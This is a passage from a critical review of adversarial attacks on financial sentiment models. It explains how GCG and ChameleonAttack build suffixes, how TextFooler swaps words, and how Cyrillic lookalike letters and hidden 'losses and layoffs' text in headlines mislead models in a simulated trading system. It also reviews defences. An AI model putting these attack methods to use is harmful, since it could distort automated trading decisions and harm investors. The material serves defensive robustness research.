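(This Σ_w has nothing to do with the trading signal Σ described earlier.) In the linear model, a flip is possible exactly when

η√Σ_w > γ

A two-dimensional example shows how much the direction matters. Let J_M be the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1), so the target moves three units for the first kind of rewording and one for the second. Let B = diag(1, 4), so the proxy moves one unit for the first kind and two for the second. Then A = diag(9, 1), the eigenvalues are 9/1 and 1/4, and λ* is 9. With a margin of 0.2, three classifiers using this embedding give the following results.

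| Classifier's direction w | Σ_w | √Σ_w | A flip needs η above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 3 | 0.067 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.4 | 1.84 | 0.108 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The index λ* is 9 in every row, yet the last classifier withstands six times the budget of the first. When w has length 1, Σ_w cannot exceed λ*, so a classifier's prediction cannot flip if η√λ* is no larger than its margin. Here that guarantee holds up to η = 0.067, which is the exact limit for the first classifier but far below the limit for the third.

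The adjusted margin, Z_w, is the margin divided by √Σ_w, and it is the threshold in the last column. Sentences with a low Z_w are easier to flip. The paper also defines a version that subtracts η√Σ_w from the margin and treats the margin as negative if the original answer was wrong. That version tracks accuracy under attack, while Z_w doesn't use the labels and tracks the flip rate.

### Turning FinBERT's sentences into geometry

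The researchers tested the theory on FinBERT, using a small public embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as the proxy. They drew 200 PhraseBank sentences on whose labels all annotators had agreed, and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. Because real wording isn't continuous, they used two approximations.

One approximation replaces each word with a blend of all 30,522 words and word fragments in the vocabulary, with 99.994% of the weight on the original. Small shifts of weight change the input smoothly, so software can calculate both Jacobians directly. The same blend can go into both the proxy and FinBERT because they share a vocabulary. The published figures use 32 random directions of change per sentence.

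The other approximation starts from real paraphrases, generated with the attack from *Battle of Transformers*. After filtering, 185 sentences were usable, with a median of 35 paraphrases each. Each paraphrase gives one direction of change, and the linear model allows these directions to be combined freely, for example by taking half of one and subtracting a third of another, even if no sentence corresponds to the result.

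### Most of the movement misses the classifier

The first of the five experiments checked that Σ_w stays below λ*. It did for every sentence under both approximations, but this is a theorem, so the result mainly confirms that the code works. The median ratio of λ* to Σ_w was about 110 with blended words and about 30 with real paraphrases. Both quantities are squared, so in terms of distance, blended words can move FinBERT's embedding roughly eleven times as far overall as along the classifier's direction, and real paraphrases can move it roughly five times as far.

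This quantifies the original attack's weakness, which is that it rewards movement of the embedding in any direction. Ranking the same paraphrases by their movement along w would probably flip more sentences, so the published 30% for PhraseBank is unlikely to be FinBERT's worst case.

The gap also makes λ* a poor basis for guarantees. In the third experiment, the researchers calculated the share of sentences that the linear model predicts an attacker could flip at each budget, and compared it with two upper limits from the theory. The limit based on λ* reached 100% almost immediately, and the one based on Σ_w did so by a budget of about 0.2. The closest real paraphrase was at a distance of about 0.25 from its original. At that distance and beyond, both limits were 100%, so they didn't guarantee that any sentence would resist an attack.

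### How far the straight line holds

The linear model assumes that embeddings move in a straight line, and the second experiment measured how far this holds. The researchers pushed the blended words in the worst direction and compared the real change in FinBERT's score with the predicted one. The two agreed up to a budget of about 0.03, beyond which the real change was smaller than predicted. The nearest real paraphrases were about eight times as far away. The researchers had to use much looser blends, with only 42% of the weight on the original word, because sharper ones left the linear range at even smaller budgets.

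The predicted budgets for real paraphrases are therefore extrapolations. Even if they are wrong, the ranking of sentences could be right, because a sentence is probably more fragile if it is near a boundary and its score approaches that boundary quickly than if it is far away. The fifth experiment tests the ranking.

### Did the adjusted margin predict real flips?

For each of the 185 sentences, the researchers recorded which paraphrases changed FinBERT's answer and how far the nearest of these was from the original. The paper reports that the adjusted margin, Z_w, separated sentences that flipped within the median budget from those that did not with an AUC of 0.91. This means that a random sentence that flipped has a lower Z_w than a random sentence that did not 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rank correlation between Z_w and the distance of the nearest successful paraphrase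 was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical order.

Three things make this less impressive than it looks.

The paper computes Z_w from the movements of the same paraphrases whose flips it then uses Z_w to predict. If a paraphrase at proxy distance d crosses the boundary between the two classes in question, that paraphrase is itself one of the changes the linear model allows, so Z_w can't be greater than d, apart from a small correction for the constant added to B. This nearly guarantees the paper's finding that every sentence needed a larger budget than Z_w predicted, however the embedding behaves. The paper instead attributes the finding to the embedding's failure to keep moving in a straight line. A fairer test would compute Z_w from half of the paraphrases and predict flips among the other half, or use the Z_w from blended words, which needs no paraphrases. The blended-word version would also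 be more useful, because anyone who already has 35 paraphrases can just run FinBERT on them.

Experiment 5 also does not compare the geometric measure with the ordinary margin γ, which is quick to calculate with FinBERT. Under almost any theory, sentences close to a boundary should flip more easily. If γ alone had an AUC of 0.90, the geometric measure would add very little.

Finally, the sample sizes are hard to reconcile. The correlation is supposed to cover only sentences that flipped, and the paper gives 184 of them. But in the fourth experiment, trying every available paraphrase flipped only 39% of the 185 sentences, or about 72. The correlation may include flips at distances beyond the largest budget in that experiment, in which case 39% greatly understates FinBERT's weakness. Or it may include sentences that never flipped, and so partly measure whether a sentence flips at all.

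The evidence supports using Z_w to decide which sentences to inspect first. It doesn't support reading Z_w as the budget an attacker needs.

### Why a failed search proves little

The fourth experiment compared a real search with the theoretical worst case. The search flipped 39% of sentences with every paraphrase, while the linear model predicted 97% for the largest budgets and 76% with blended words. The search was unlikely to exceed the prediction, because the linear model includes every real paraphrase and all their combinations. The search may have missed paraphrases that work, and the linear model counts combinations that no sentence can express, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes to the 58-point gap.

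It does show that the search was sparse. The researchers looked at where the paraphrases fell along the most efficient path towards another class. At budgets below about 0.35, the typical sentence had no paraphrases spread along this path. At higher budgets, the largest empty stretch still took up about 83% of the path.

One paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning but changes the model's answer proves that the sentence is vulnerable, whereas a failed search shows only that the paraphrases it tried don't work. If a search found no flips for any of 185 independently drawn sentences, one could say with 95% confidence that the same search would succeed on at most 1.6% of similar sentences. That bound would not apply to a search with a better paraphrase generator.

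The paper proves that if every point within the budget has a paraphrase close by, failure to find a flip implies approximate robustness in the linear model, for a slightly smaller budget. But with 32 directions of change, having a paraphrase within a tenth of the budget of every point takes more than 10³⁰ paraphrases, which is far too many to generate. An attacker who knows the classifier's direction can search along a single line instead, which takes perhaps ten well-placed points, but it is difficult to write real sentences that land on that line.

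The asymmetry also makes models harder to compare. A model may have a lower flip rate because it is more robust, or because the paraphrase generator happened to change sentences in directions to which the other model was more sensitive.

### Points that are not sentences, and sentences that change their meaning

A region of embedding space contains infinitely many points, and few of them correspond to anything a person could write. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They studied the related problem of proving that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a region around a sentence. Smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning, so the proofs had little practical value. Regions shaped around the embeddings of actual rewordings were easier to verify and contained more of these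 sentences. This is a reason to trust Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's paraphrase-based results more than those from blended words, though combinations of paraphrases can still fail to match any real sentence.

The opposite problem occurs when a real sentence lies inside the region but means something else. Casadio and colleagues describe a user who says they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?" A language model reworded this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. A classifier that gives the same answer to both versions is stable but wrong about one of them.

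The budget η depends on the proxy to exclude such cases, and embedding models are often bad at this. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that they typically give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" a high similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which negation scores even higher than a harmless edit. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant funding produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence produced 0.98. These similarities correspond to distances of about 0.28 and 0.20, so a budget of 0.25 would admit the negation and reject the harmless edit. Embedding models don't obviously do better in finance. *FinMTEB* (2025), a benchmark of embedding models on financial text, found that simply comparing word counts was better than sophisticated embeddings at judging how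 similar financial sentences are.

A weak proxy can even make a good target look vulnerable. Suppose the proxy hardly distinguishes "profit rose" from "profit fell", while the target separates them clearly, as it should. The distance between the two sentences is then tiny as measured by the proxy but large as measured by the target, so λ* is large. The index would wrongly indicate a vulnerability, because the target only captures the difference in meaning better than the proxy does.

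*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) suggests a useful addition. For each sentence, one lists changes that preserve the meaning and changes that alter it, then measures the largest movement in the embedding caused by the first list and the smallest caused by the second. A good encoder has a small first number and a larger second one. The second number is needed because an encoder that gave every sentence the same embedding would be perfectly stable under paraphrase but useless.

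### Measuring plain BERT the same way

FinBERT was the only target, so a comparison with plain BERT is still missing. Araci trained both models on the same labelled PhraseBank sentences, and on sentences whose labels were unanimous, BERT reached 96% accuracy and FinBERT 97%. Because their clean accuracy is so similar, a difference in robustness would be hard to attribute to one model being better at the task. BERT also shares the proxy's vocabulary, so both approximations would work. RoBERTa splits words differently, so the blended words could not be used with this proxy.

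A comparison of FinBERT and BERT would use Z_w, because λ* depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying all of a model's embeddings by 10 and dividing its classifier's weights by 10 would raise λ* a hundredfold without changing Z_w or any prediction. If FinBERT had lower values of Z_w than BERT on the same sentences, financial training would have made it easier to flip, and higher values would suggest that the training protected it. Splitting Z_w into its two parts would help to explain the result, since financial training might widen the margin, reduce the sensitivity to rewording, or improve one at the expense of the other.

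The paraphrases would again have to come from an attacker that favours neither model, and the test sentences should be ones that neither model was trained on. If the released FinBERT used Araci's training split, it was probably trained on about 120 of the 190 test sentences and their labels. Training tends to widen margins on the sentences it uses, so FinBERT may well be more fragile on new text than these experiments suggest.

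Separating the results by type of sentence would also be useful. In Araci's tests, FinBERT's most common error on unaltered text was already a failure to compare two figures, the same weakness that GPT-4o's paraphrases exploited. If FinBERT and BERT were equally fragile on such sentences, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as their design or the labelled examples, than the extra financial text.

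Training for the task may matter more than the subject of the text. In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) measured how unevenly BERT's layers respond to small changes in different directions. Inputs that attackers had altered stood out in the last layer of BERT models trained for a classification task, but not in BERT before such training. This is weak evidence, because the paper's abstract gives a different direction for the effect. If the result holds up, plain BERT trained on PhraseBank might have much the same weak spots as FinBERT.

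## Word swaps and optimised suffixes against BERT, RoBERTa, FinBERT and FinGPT

In a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Liu and colleagues compared FinBERT with plain BERT, a comparison missing from both the paraphrase experiments and the geometric measure. They ran six attacks on FinBERT, FinGPT, BERT and RoBERTa, using the Financial PhraseBank, Twitter Financial News Sentiment and StockEmotions datasets. The finance-tuned models resisted word swaps better than the general ones but did worse against the strongest attacks, which append text to the sentence.

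### Swapping words or adding a suffix

TextFooler, a widely used word-swapping attack, comes from *Is BERT Really Robust?* by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019). It deletes each word of a sentence in turn and ranks the words by how far the model's confidence in the right class falls. Starting with the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, drops those that are a different part of speech or that move the sentence's embedding too far, and tries the rest. If one changes the predicted class, the attack stops. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word. The attacker needs the model's confidence scores but not its internals.

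GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) leaves the sentence unchanged and appends a string of tokens (words or word fragments). Its developers designed it for jailbreaks, but *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) explains how to use it against a classifier. The attack starts with ten arbitrary tokens. It uses gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would bring the model closest to the class the attacker wants, tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. This requires white-box access, and the resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

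### How ChameleonAttack builds its text

Liu and colleagues' own method, ChameleonAttack, also begins with a suffix. Let x be the original text, s the suffix and y the output the attacker wants, which has M tokens. The attack tries to minimise the loss

L(s) = −Σ log p(y_k | x, s, y_1, …, y_{k−1}), summed over k = 1 to M

The loss is close to 0 when the model is almost certain to give the wanted output. A classifier like FinBERT outputs a single label, so its loss is minus the logarithm of the wanted label's probability.

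BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁴ suffixes of ten tokens, far too many to try. ChameleonAttack therefore replaces each token with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, much as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari did, so that gradients can guide small changes in the weights. A real token is a special case of a blend, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on everything else. The set of blends thus includes every real suffix, and the minimum over a larger set can't be higher:

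lowest loss over all blends ≤ lowest loss over all real suffixes

This inequality, the paper's theoretical result, limits how low the loss of any real suffix can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a good blend leads to a good suffix. Suppose the suffix is one token long and the vocabulary has three tokens. Token A gives the wanted label a probability of 0.20 (a loss of 1.61), B gives 0.25 (1.39) and C gives 0.45 (0.80). An equal blend of A and B might give 0.90 (0.11). The bound holds because 0.11 is below 0.80, but choosing the token with the most weight in the blend gives A or B, both worse than C.

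To reduce this problem, ChameleonAttack makes the blends sparser as the attack gets closer to succeeding. At each position, it keeps the S largest weights, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. S is e^m, where m is the number of target tokens the model does not yet predict. S falls from about 20 when three tokens are still wrong to 1 when none are, which leaves a single real token at each position. If S isn't a whole number, the method rounds it up or down at random. For S = 2.72, it keeps three weights 72% of the time and two weights 28% of the time. When the target output is a single label, m can only be 0 or 1, so the adaptive schedule has only two settings.

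The second stage uses a version of T5, a Google model that converts one text into another, to rewrite the gibberish suffix as fluent language. The attacker then appends the result to the original sentence.

### The ranking depends on the attack

The table gives each attack's success rate in per cent, as a range across the three datasets and their sentiment labels. GCG builds on AutoPrompt, an older gradient search. Momentum and AmpleGCG are later variants of GCG.

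| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 9–12 | 12–15 | 6–9 | 8–11 |
| AutoPrompt | 20–22 | 23–26 | 16–19 | 18–21 |
| GCG | 68–72 | 58–61 | 73–76 | 75–78 |
| Momentum | 75–78 | 64–67 | 79–83 | 81–85 |
| AmpleGCG | 78–81 | 68–71 | 82–86 | 84–88 |
| ChameleonAttack | 88–91 | 85–87 | 91–93 | 89–92 |

RoBERTa is the most fragile model in the first two rows and the most robust in the other four. FinBERT goes from most robust to second most fragile under GCG and most fragile under ChameleonAttack.

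The ranking of the models seems to depend on the strength of the attack. RoBERTa does worst where attack success rates are below 26% and best where they are above 58%. AutoPrompt doesn't fit the alternative explanation that financial training protects a model against new wording but exposes it to gradient searches, because it uses gradients and the models still rank in the same order as under TextFooler.

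The adjusted margin from the geometric theory could explain this. A weak attack flips only the sentences with the smallest adjusted margins, while a strong one also flips sentences with larger margins. If FinBERT has few very fragile sentences but many moderately fragile ones, it will look robust under a weak attack and fragile under a strong one. Familiarity with PhraseBank can't fully explain FinBERT's robustness under weak attacks, since it also beats BERT under TextFooler on the other two datasets. FinBERT may have seen more of the synonyms that financial writers use. Nobody has tested either explanation on these attacks.

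The closest comparison is between FinBERT and BERT. On average, the attack success rate against FinBERT is about 3 points lower than against BERT under TextFooler, 5 points higher under GCG and 3 points higher under ChameleonAttack. Each gap has the same direction in all eight combinations of dataset and label, but the gaps are small. Under GCG, FinBERT is 15 points more fragile than RoBERTa, and about 10 of those points separate BERT from RoBERTa, two general models. Most of the reversal between FinBERT and RoBERTa therefore has little to do with finance tuning.

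An extra stage of training doesn't seem to produce a reversal by itself. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained models to detect one kind of biased text, either directly or after training on another kind. For BERT, the extra stage raised TextFooler's average success rate by about 7 points and that of A2T, a gradient-guided word-swapping attack, by about 6. Models with several training stages were generally more vulnerable, but to both kinds of attack. FinBERT's extra stage also differs in using unlabelled financial text.

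FinGPT is harder to compare with the others because its design is different, and design can greatly affect robustness. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked general models with gradient-guided word swaps. On film reviews, the attack flipped 64% of a 3-billion-parameter T5 model's correct answers, compared with 17% for an OPT model of similar size. On news topics, the figures were 21% for T5 and 23% for OPT, so the ranking changed with the task.

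Liu and colleagues' table is difficult to check because they don't identify their versions of FinBERT and FinGPT, report the classifiers' accuracy before the attack, or explain how they got "bullish" and "bearish" from FinBERT's three labels. Their definition of success also fits poorly with FinBERT's known accuracy of 89% on the whole of PhraseBank. If an attack succeeds by making a right answer wrong, and the rate is a share of all sentences, it can't exceed 89%, but ChameleonAttack's is 92.5%. If any wrong answer counts as a success, TextFooler's 7% is lower than the 11% that FinBERT gets wrong with no attack. They may have attacked only sentences that the model first classified correctly, or used a more accurate FinBERT.

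The results also vary little across types of text. ChameleonAttack's success rates against FinBERT differ by only 2 points across tweets, forum posts and news sentences, whereas GPT-4o's paraphrases changed far more of FinBERT's predictions on Twitter than on PhraseBank. ChameleonAttack nearly always works, which leaves less room for differences, but TextFooler's rates are almost as uniform.

### A weak TextFooler

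Liu and colleagues' 6–15% is far below the success rates that two other papers report for TextFooler. In the attack's original tests, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on sentences from film reviews from 86% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on about 87% of the sentences BERT had classified correctly. Financial text isn't obviously much harder to attack. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) reports a TextFooler success rate of 50.9% on PhraseBank, even though it required reworded sentences to be highly similar to the originals and rejected any that a second model judged to contradict them.

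Strict limits on how much an attack may change the meaning could explain the difference. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". When the researchers tightened the similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. If Liu and colleagues used similarly strict limits, their low figures are plausible. But GCG can't have faced the same limits, because its gibberish suffixes would fail any check of grammar or fluency. The results at the top and bottom of the table would then reflect different limits on the text as well as different search methods.

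Howe and colleagues found that GCG's success rate rises smoothly with the computing power used. Which of two models is easier to attack can change with the amount of computing power, and a single percentage for each model doesn't show this. Testing with several amounts would show whether FinBERT is always easier to attack with GCG than RoBERTa, or only with the amount used in this experiment.

### 94% on BERT and 0% on RoBERTa

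*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, RANLP 2025) seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' TextFooler results. It reports that TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of its attempts against BERT and 0% against RoBERTa. In Liu and colleagues' table, TextFooler succeeds on around one sentence in ten for BERT and slightly more often for RoBERTa.

The 0% comes from a different attack, BERTAttack, which Gidatkar and colleagues used on RoBERTa. It masks a word and uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context. By their description, the models also had different tasks, with BERT classifying phrases from film reviews as positive or negative and RoBERTa answering questions about Wikipedia articles.

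BERTAttack was tried on only 7 inputs, the ones RoBERTa got right out of 20, and it failed on all 7. Even if the true success rate were 35%, seven failures in a row would occur about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' 12–15%. The paper's summary table lists RoBERTa's initial accuracy as 20%, which would leave only 4 inputs to attack.

The result for BERT has a different weakness. BERT got only 48 of 100 answers right before the attack, which is no better than chance on a task with two possible answers. TextFooler flipped 45 of those 48. Every model that Yang and colleagues trained on the same dataset scored above 87%, so Gidatkar and colleagues probably used BERT without training its final layer for the task. If so, its right answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to change. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a working classifier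 would resist TextFooler.

Turbal and colleagues offer a better comparison because they trained both models on the same three tasks and attacked both with TextFooler. Without the extra training stage, the attack succeeded on 56–62% of BERT's correct answers and 45–68% of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa was more robust on two tasks and less robust on the third, so there seems to be no large, general difference between the models under word swaps.

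### Does the added text change the true sentiment?

ChameleonAttack leaves the original sentence intact, but the text it adds can change the overall sentiment. For example, if "Orders have since recovered strongly" is added to "Operating profit fell to €5m from €7m", many investors would see the longer text as neutral or even positive. A model that changes its answer would then be right, but the experiment would count the change as a successful attack.

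The ablation makes this a serious concern. Liu and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time and reported results for FinBERT on PhraseBank.

| Version | Success | Naturalness (1–5) | Similarity (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| No rewriting into fluent text | 93.1% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Heaviest token instead of adaptive sparsity | 72.8% | 4.2 | 0.80 |
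| Sparsity fixed at S = 10 | 81.5% | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| Random suffix, then rewriting | 12.3% | 3.9 | 0.65 |

The sparsity schedule adds 11 to 20 points, and the gradient search is essential. Most surprisingly, rewriting the suffix takes away only 0.6 points. GCG-style suffixes depend on their exact tokens, so a rewrite in ordinary language should ruin most of them. The fine-tuned T5 may have learned to preserve whatever misleads FinBERT. Alternatively, the gradient search may have found strongly positive or negative tokens, which T5 then turned into a sentence with the same sentiment. A random suffix would have no consistent sentiment, which would explain why it rarely works even after rewriting. Reading a sample of the appended sentences would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

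The similarity of 0.85 doesn't establish that the texts kept their original sentiment, because it compares embeddings, which often change little when a sentence is negated. Roth and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model to fool a sentiment classifier, accepting only texts with a similarity of at least 0.8 that passed their contradiction check. Its success rate on PhraseBank reached 88.1%, but in a small human check only 59% of its successful texts kept their original sentiment label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-swapping attack. Before this training, the model's paraphrases always kept the label, but its attacks succeeded about one-eighth as often. If 50–59% of ChameleonAttack's successful texts kept their labels, its success rate on FinBERT, counting only those texts, would be about 46–55%. This is only an illustration because the methods differ, and Liu and colleagues don't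 report a human check of whether their texts kept their labels.

Howe and colleagues handled this problem better. They designed two of their tasks so that a suffix couldn't change the right answer, and for the others they inspected a random sample by hand.

A language model also gave the naturalness scores, although the paper concludes that human evaluators could not notice the changes. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine word-based attacks, and recognised about 60% of the altered ones as computer-edited. ChameleonAttack's fluent sentences may be harder to spot than swapped words. Whether people notice the changes matters less for a trading system whose input nobody reads, since the text only has to get past automatic checks.

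### Filters, a detector and adversarial training

Liu and colleagues tested three defences of FinBERT on PhraseBank. The first, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. The second, a detector, is a separate model trained to recognise adversarial inputs. The third, adversarial training, adds attacked sentences with their correct labels to FinBERT's training data.

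| Defence | ChameleonAttack | GCG | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 75.4% | 7.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 88.0% | 60.5% | 5.2% |
| Detector | 85.0% | 55.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial training | 75.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% |

Adversarial training was the most effective defence against every attack, but ChameleonAttack still succeeded against it three times out of four. ChameleonAttack evades the perplexity filter because its text is fluent. Howe and colleagues found that BEAST also got past a perplexity filter. BEAST is a suffix attack that produces fluent text by drawing its tokens from a small language model's likely continuations.

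The filter flagged 11% of ChameleonAttack's texts, 34% of GCG's and 72% of TextFooler's. It is odd that it caught TextFooler more often than GCG, because a string of unrelated tokens should look less probable than a sentence with a few synonyms swapped in. The success rates also fell by less than the detection rates would suggest. TextFooler's fell by only about a quarter, from 7.0% to 5.2%, so most of its flagged texts would have failed anyway. That is possible, because TextFooler keeps changing words until it succeeds, and its failed attempts may be the most heavily edited.

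Liu and colleagues don't report how many genuine headlines each defence rejects or how accurate the retrained FinBERT is on ordinary text. A fund would also need both figures. For example, a filter that blocks one real headline in ten could cost the fund more money than a rare attack.

The 75% is probably not the limit of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the retrained model might resist ChameleonAttack better if its training data included ChameleonAttack's own texts. This would take little computation for a model as small as FinBERT but a lot for one the size of FinGPT, because each training step requires new attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating the attacks takes about two-thirds of the computation even in a faster variant that alters the model's internal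 representations instead of words. Its method cuts the total by about 30% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. Attackers can also respond by using more computing power. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attack success rate went up, although the attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger.

### Attacks on financial agents

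Liu and colleagues also attacked three financial agents, systems that use a language model to analyse a company or forecast a price. They ran FinRobot, ForcastLLM and Self-Reflective LLM on each of three general models. The "success rate" they report here is the accuracy drop, so the last column below gives that drop divided by the initial accuracy.

| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reported "success rate" | Share of initial accuracy lost (calculated) |
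|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87–90% | 34–38% | 52–53% | 58–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75–81% | 27–34% | 47–48% | 58–64% |
| Falcon-7B | 53–60% | 17–22% | 37–38% | 63–68% |

Falcon lost the largest share of its correct answers. It looks the most robust by the reported measure only because it had fewer correct answers to lose. The choice of agent made little difference, which suggests that the extra steps around the base model, including one agent's self-reflection, gave little protection.

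It is unclear what the agents' accuracy measures. The paper's title refers to stock prediction, but 90% accuracy would be extraordinary for forecasts of share prices, so the agents were probably classifying the sentiment of the news. The experiment doesn't measure trades or losses. None of its agents has a finance-tuned base model, so it can't show whether FinBERT and FinGPT's extra fragility under strong attacks carries over to agents.

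## Lookalike characters and hidden text in headlines read by ten models

Rizvani and colleagues simulated the trades and losses that Liu and colleagues' experiment with financial agents left out. They tested three finance-tuned and seven general models, which is probably the broadest direct comparison so far. The finance-tuned models were among the easiest to mislead, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the hardest. But several of the published figures are inconsistent with each other, which weakens the experiment as evidence about finance tuning.

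### One stock on one day

In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) attacked a system that traded on price forecasts alone. The 2026 experiment adds headlines to that system. An LSTM network forecasts each stock's next-day price from the last 50 days of prices and trading volumes. The system combines this forecast with the smoothed sentiment of the headlines that a language model has matched to the stock.

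The simulation starts with $1 million in February 2024 and runs for 14 months. It covers ten large US companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Eli Lilly, ExxonMobil, JPMorgan, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The system makes at most one decision per stock per day, trades at the next morning's opening price and pays a small cost on each trade. It earned 7.9% using price forecasts alone and 19.2% when it also used headlines scored by FinBERT.

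The attacker chooses one stock and one day and alters every headline about that stock on that day. All other headlines and all prices stay the same. The researchers ran a separate simulation for each combination of stock, day and attack, about 8,000 in total, and compared each final return with the final return of the run without an attack.

The lookalike attack replaces letters in the company's name with similar Cyrillic ones. It changes only the last letter of "Nvidia" and only the "M" in "JPMorgan". Most of the substitutions are invisible, but a careful reader might notice the one in "Амazon", because the Cyrillic "м" looks like a small capital. The Cyrillic letters cause the tokenizer to split a familiar name into unusual tokens. If the model can't match the name to one of the ten companies, it answers "unrecognized" and the system ignores the headline.

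The hidden-text attack leaves the company's name unchanged and adds the phrase "losses and layoffs" inside web code that stops browsers from displaying it. The system still assigns the headline to the right company but may give it the wrong sentiment.

The paper follows both attacks through nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024. Before either attack, the system recognised the company in eight of them, and FinBERT's scores for those eight averaged +0.45. With a Cyrillic letter in the company's name, the system recognised it in none of them. The sentiment scores hardly changed, by at most 0.22, but they no longer counted towards Nvidia. Hidden text lowered the average for the same eight headlines to −0.94.

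The hidden text lowers Nvidia's seven-day average sentiment by about 0.20. The lookalikes lower it by about 0.06, if the system counts a day without recognised headlines as 0. The lookalike attack can also raise sentiment, because it removes bad news as easily as good news, while hidden text can only make the news look worse.

### Results for ten models

In the table below, recognition is the share of headlines that the model matched to the right company. The reversal rate is the share whose sentiment switched between positive and negative after the hidden text was added. The sentiment shift is the average change in sentiment on the scale from −1 to +1.

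| Model | Return without attack | Recognition, before → after | Recognition lost (points) | Reversed by hidden text | Sentiment shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% → 0.9% | 89.1 | 65.6% | −1.03 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% → 12.8% | 80.4 | 84.0% | −0.31 |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% → 11.2% | 79.7 | 85.0% | −0.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 91.3% → 12.1% | 79.2 | 86.0% | −0.52 |
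| GPT-4o mini | 15.9% | 89.4% → 14.1% | 75.3 | 46.0% | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9% → 36.0% | 58.9 | 45.0% | −0.04 |
| "4o-mini-high" | 16.1% | 94.4% → 35.7% | 58.7 | 80.7% | −0.99 |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95.0% → 46.4% | 48.6 | 86.4% | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% → 50.0% | 44.5 | 43.0% | −0.10 |
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% → 88.4% | 8.3 | 40.0% | −0.90 |

The three finance-tuned models lost the most recognition, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model from Google, lost almost exactly as much as FinLLaMA. With hidden text, Gemini and o3 Pro reversed slightly more often than any finance-tuned model and much more often than FinBERT.

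The effect of finance tuning is also hard to separate from the effect of size. FinBERT has roughly 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the FinGPT version tested has 6 billion, and FinLLaMA has 7 billion. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, but most of them are almost certainly much larger. To show what finance tuning did, the experiment would have to compare FinLLaMA with the plain Llama model it came from, but it doesn't include that model.

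General encoders have the same weakness. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes an attack on a version of RoBERTa that detects AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters with lookalikes let 13% of the texts escape detection, and replacing 20% let 41% escape. The paper attributes this to lookalikes turning common tokens into rare or unknown ones, an effect that isn't specific to financial text.

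A more basic problem with FinBERT's recognition result is that FinBERT is a sentiment classifier, so it can't follow prompts or name companies. The paper prints the prompt it used for naming companies, but Rizvani and colleagues don't explain how they got company names from FinBERT. If another language model did the naming, the fall from 90.0% to 0.9% measures that model's weakness. The 90.0% is also inconsistent with the paper's statement that a manual check of about 7,000 company matches found no errors.

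### Did reasoning protect o3?

Rizvani and colleagues attribute o3's robustness to its reasoning, which they believe allowed it to detect and correct the Cyrillic letters. This is an inference, because the paper reports only the model's answers, not its reasoning.

The recognition results partly support the explanation. The three models that kept the most recognition, o3, GPT-5 and o3 Pro, are all reasoning models. But o3 Pro, a version of o3 that OpenAI designed to think for longer, lost almost six times as much recognition as o3. The researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and for OpenAI's reasoning models such a limit normally includes the reasoning. Perhaps o3 Pro sometimes ran out of tokens before it answered.

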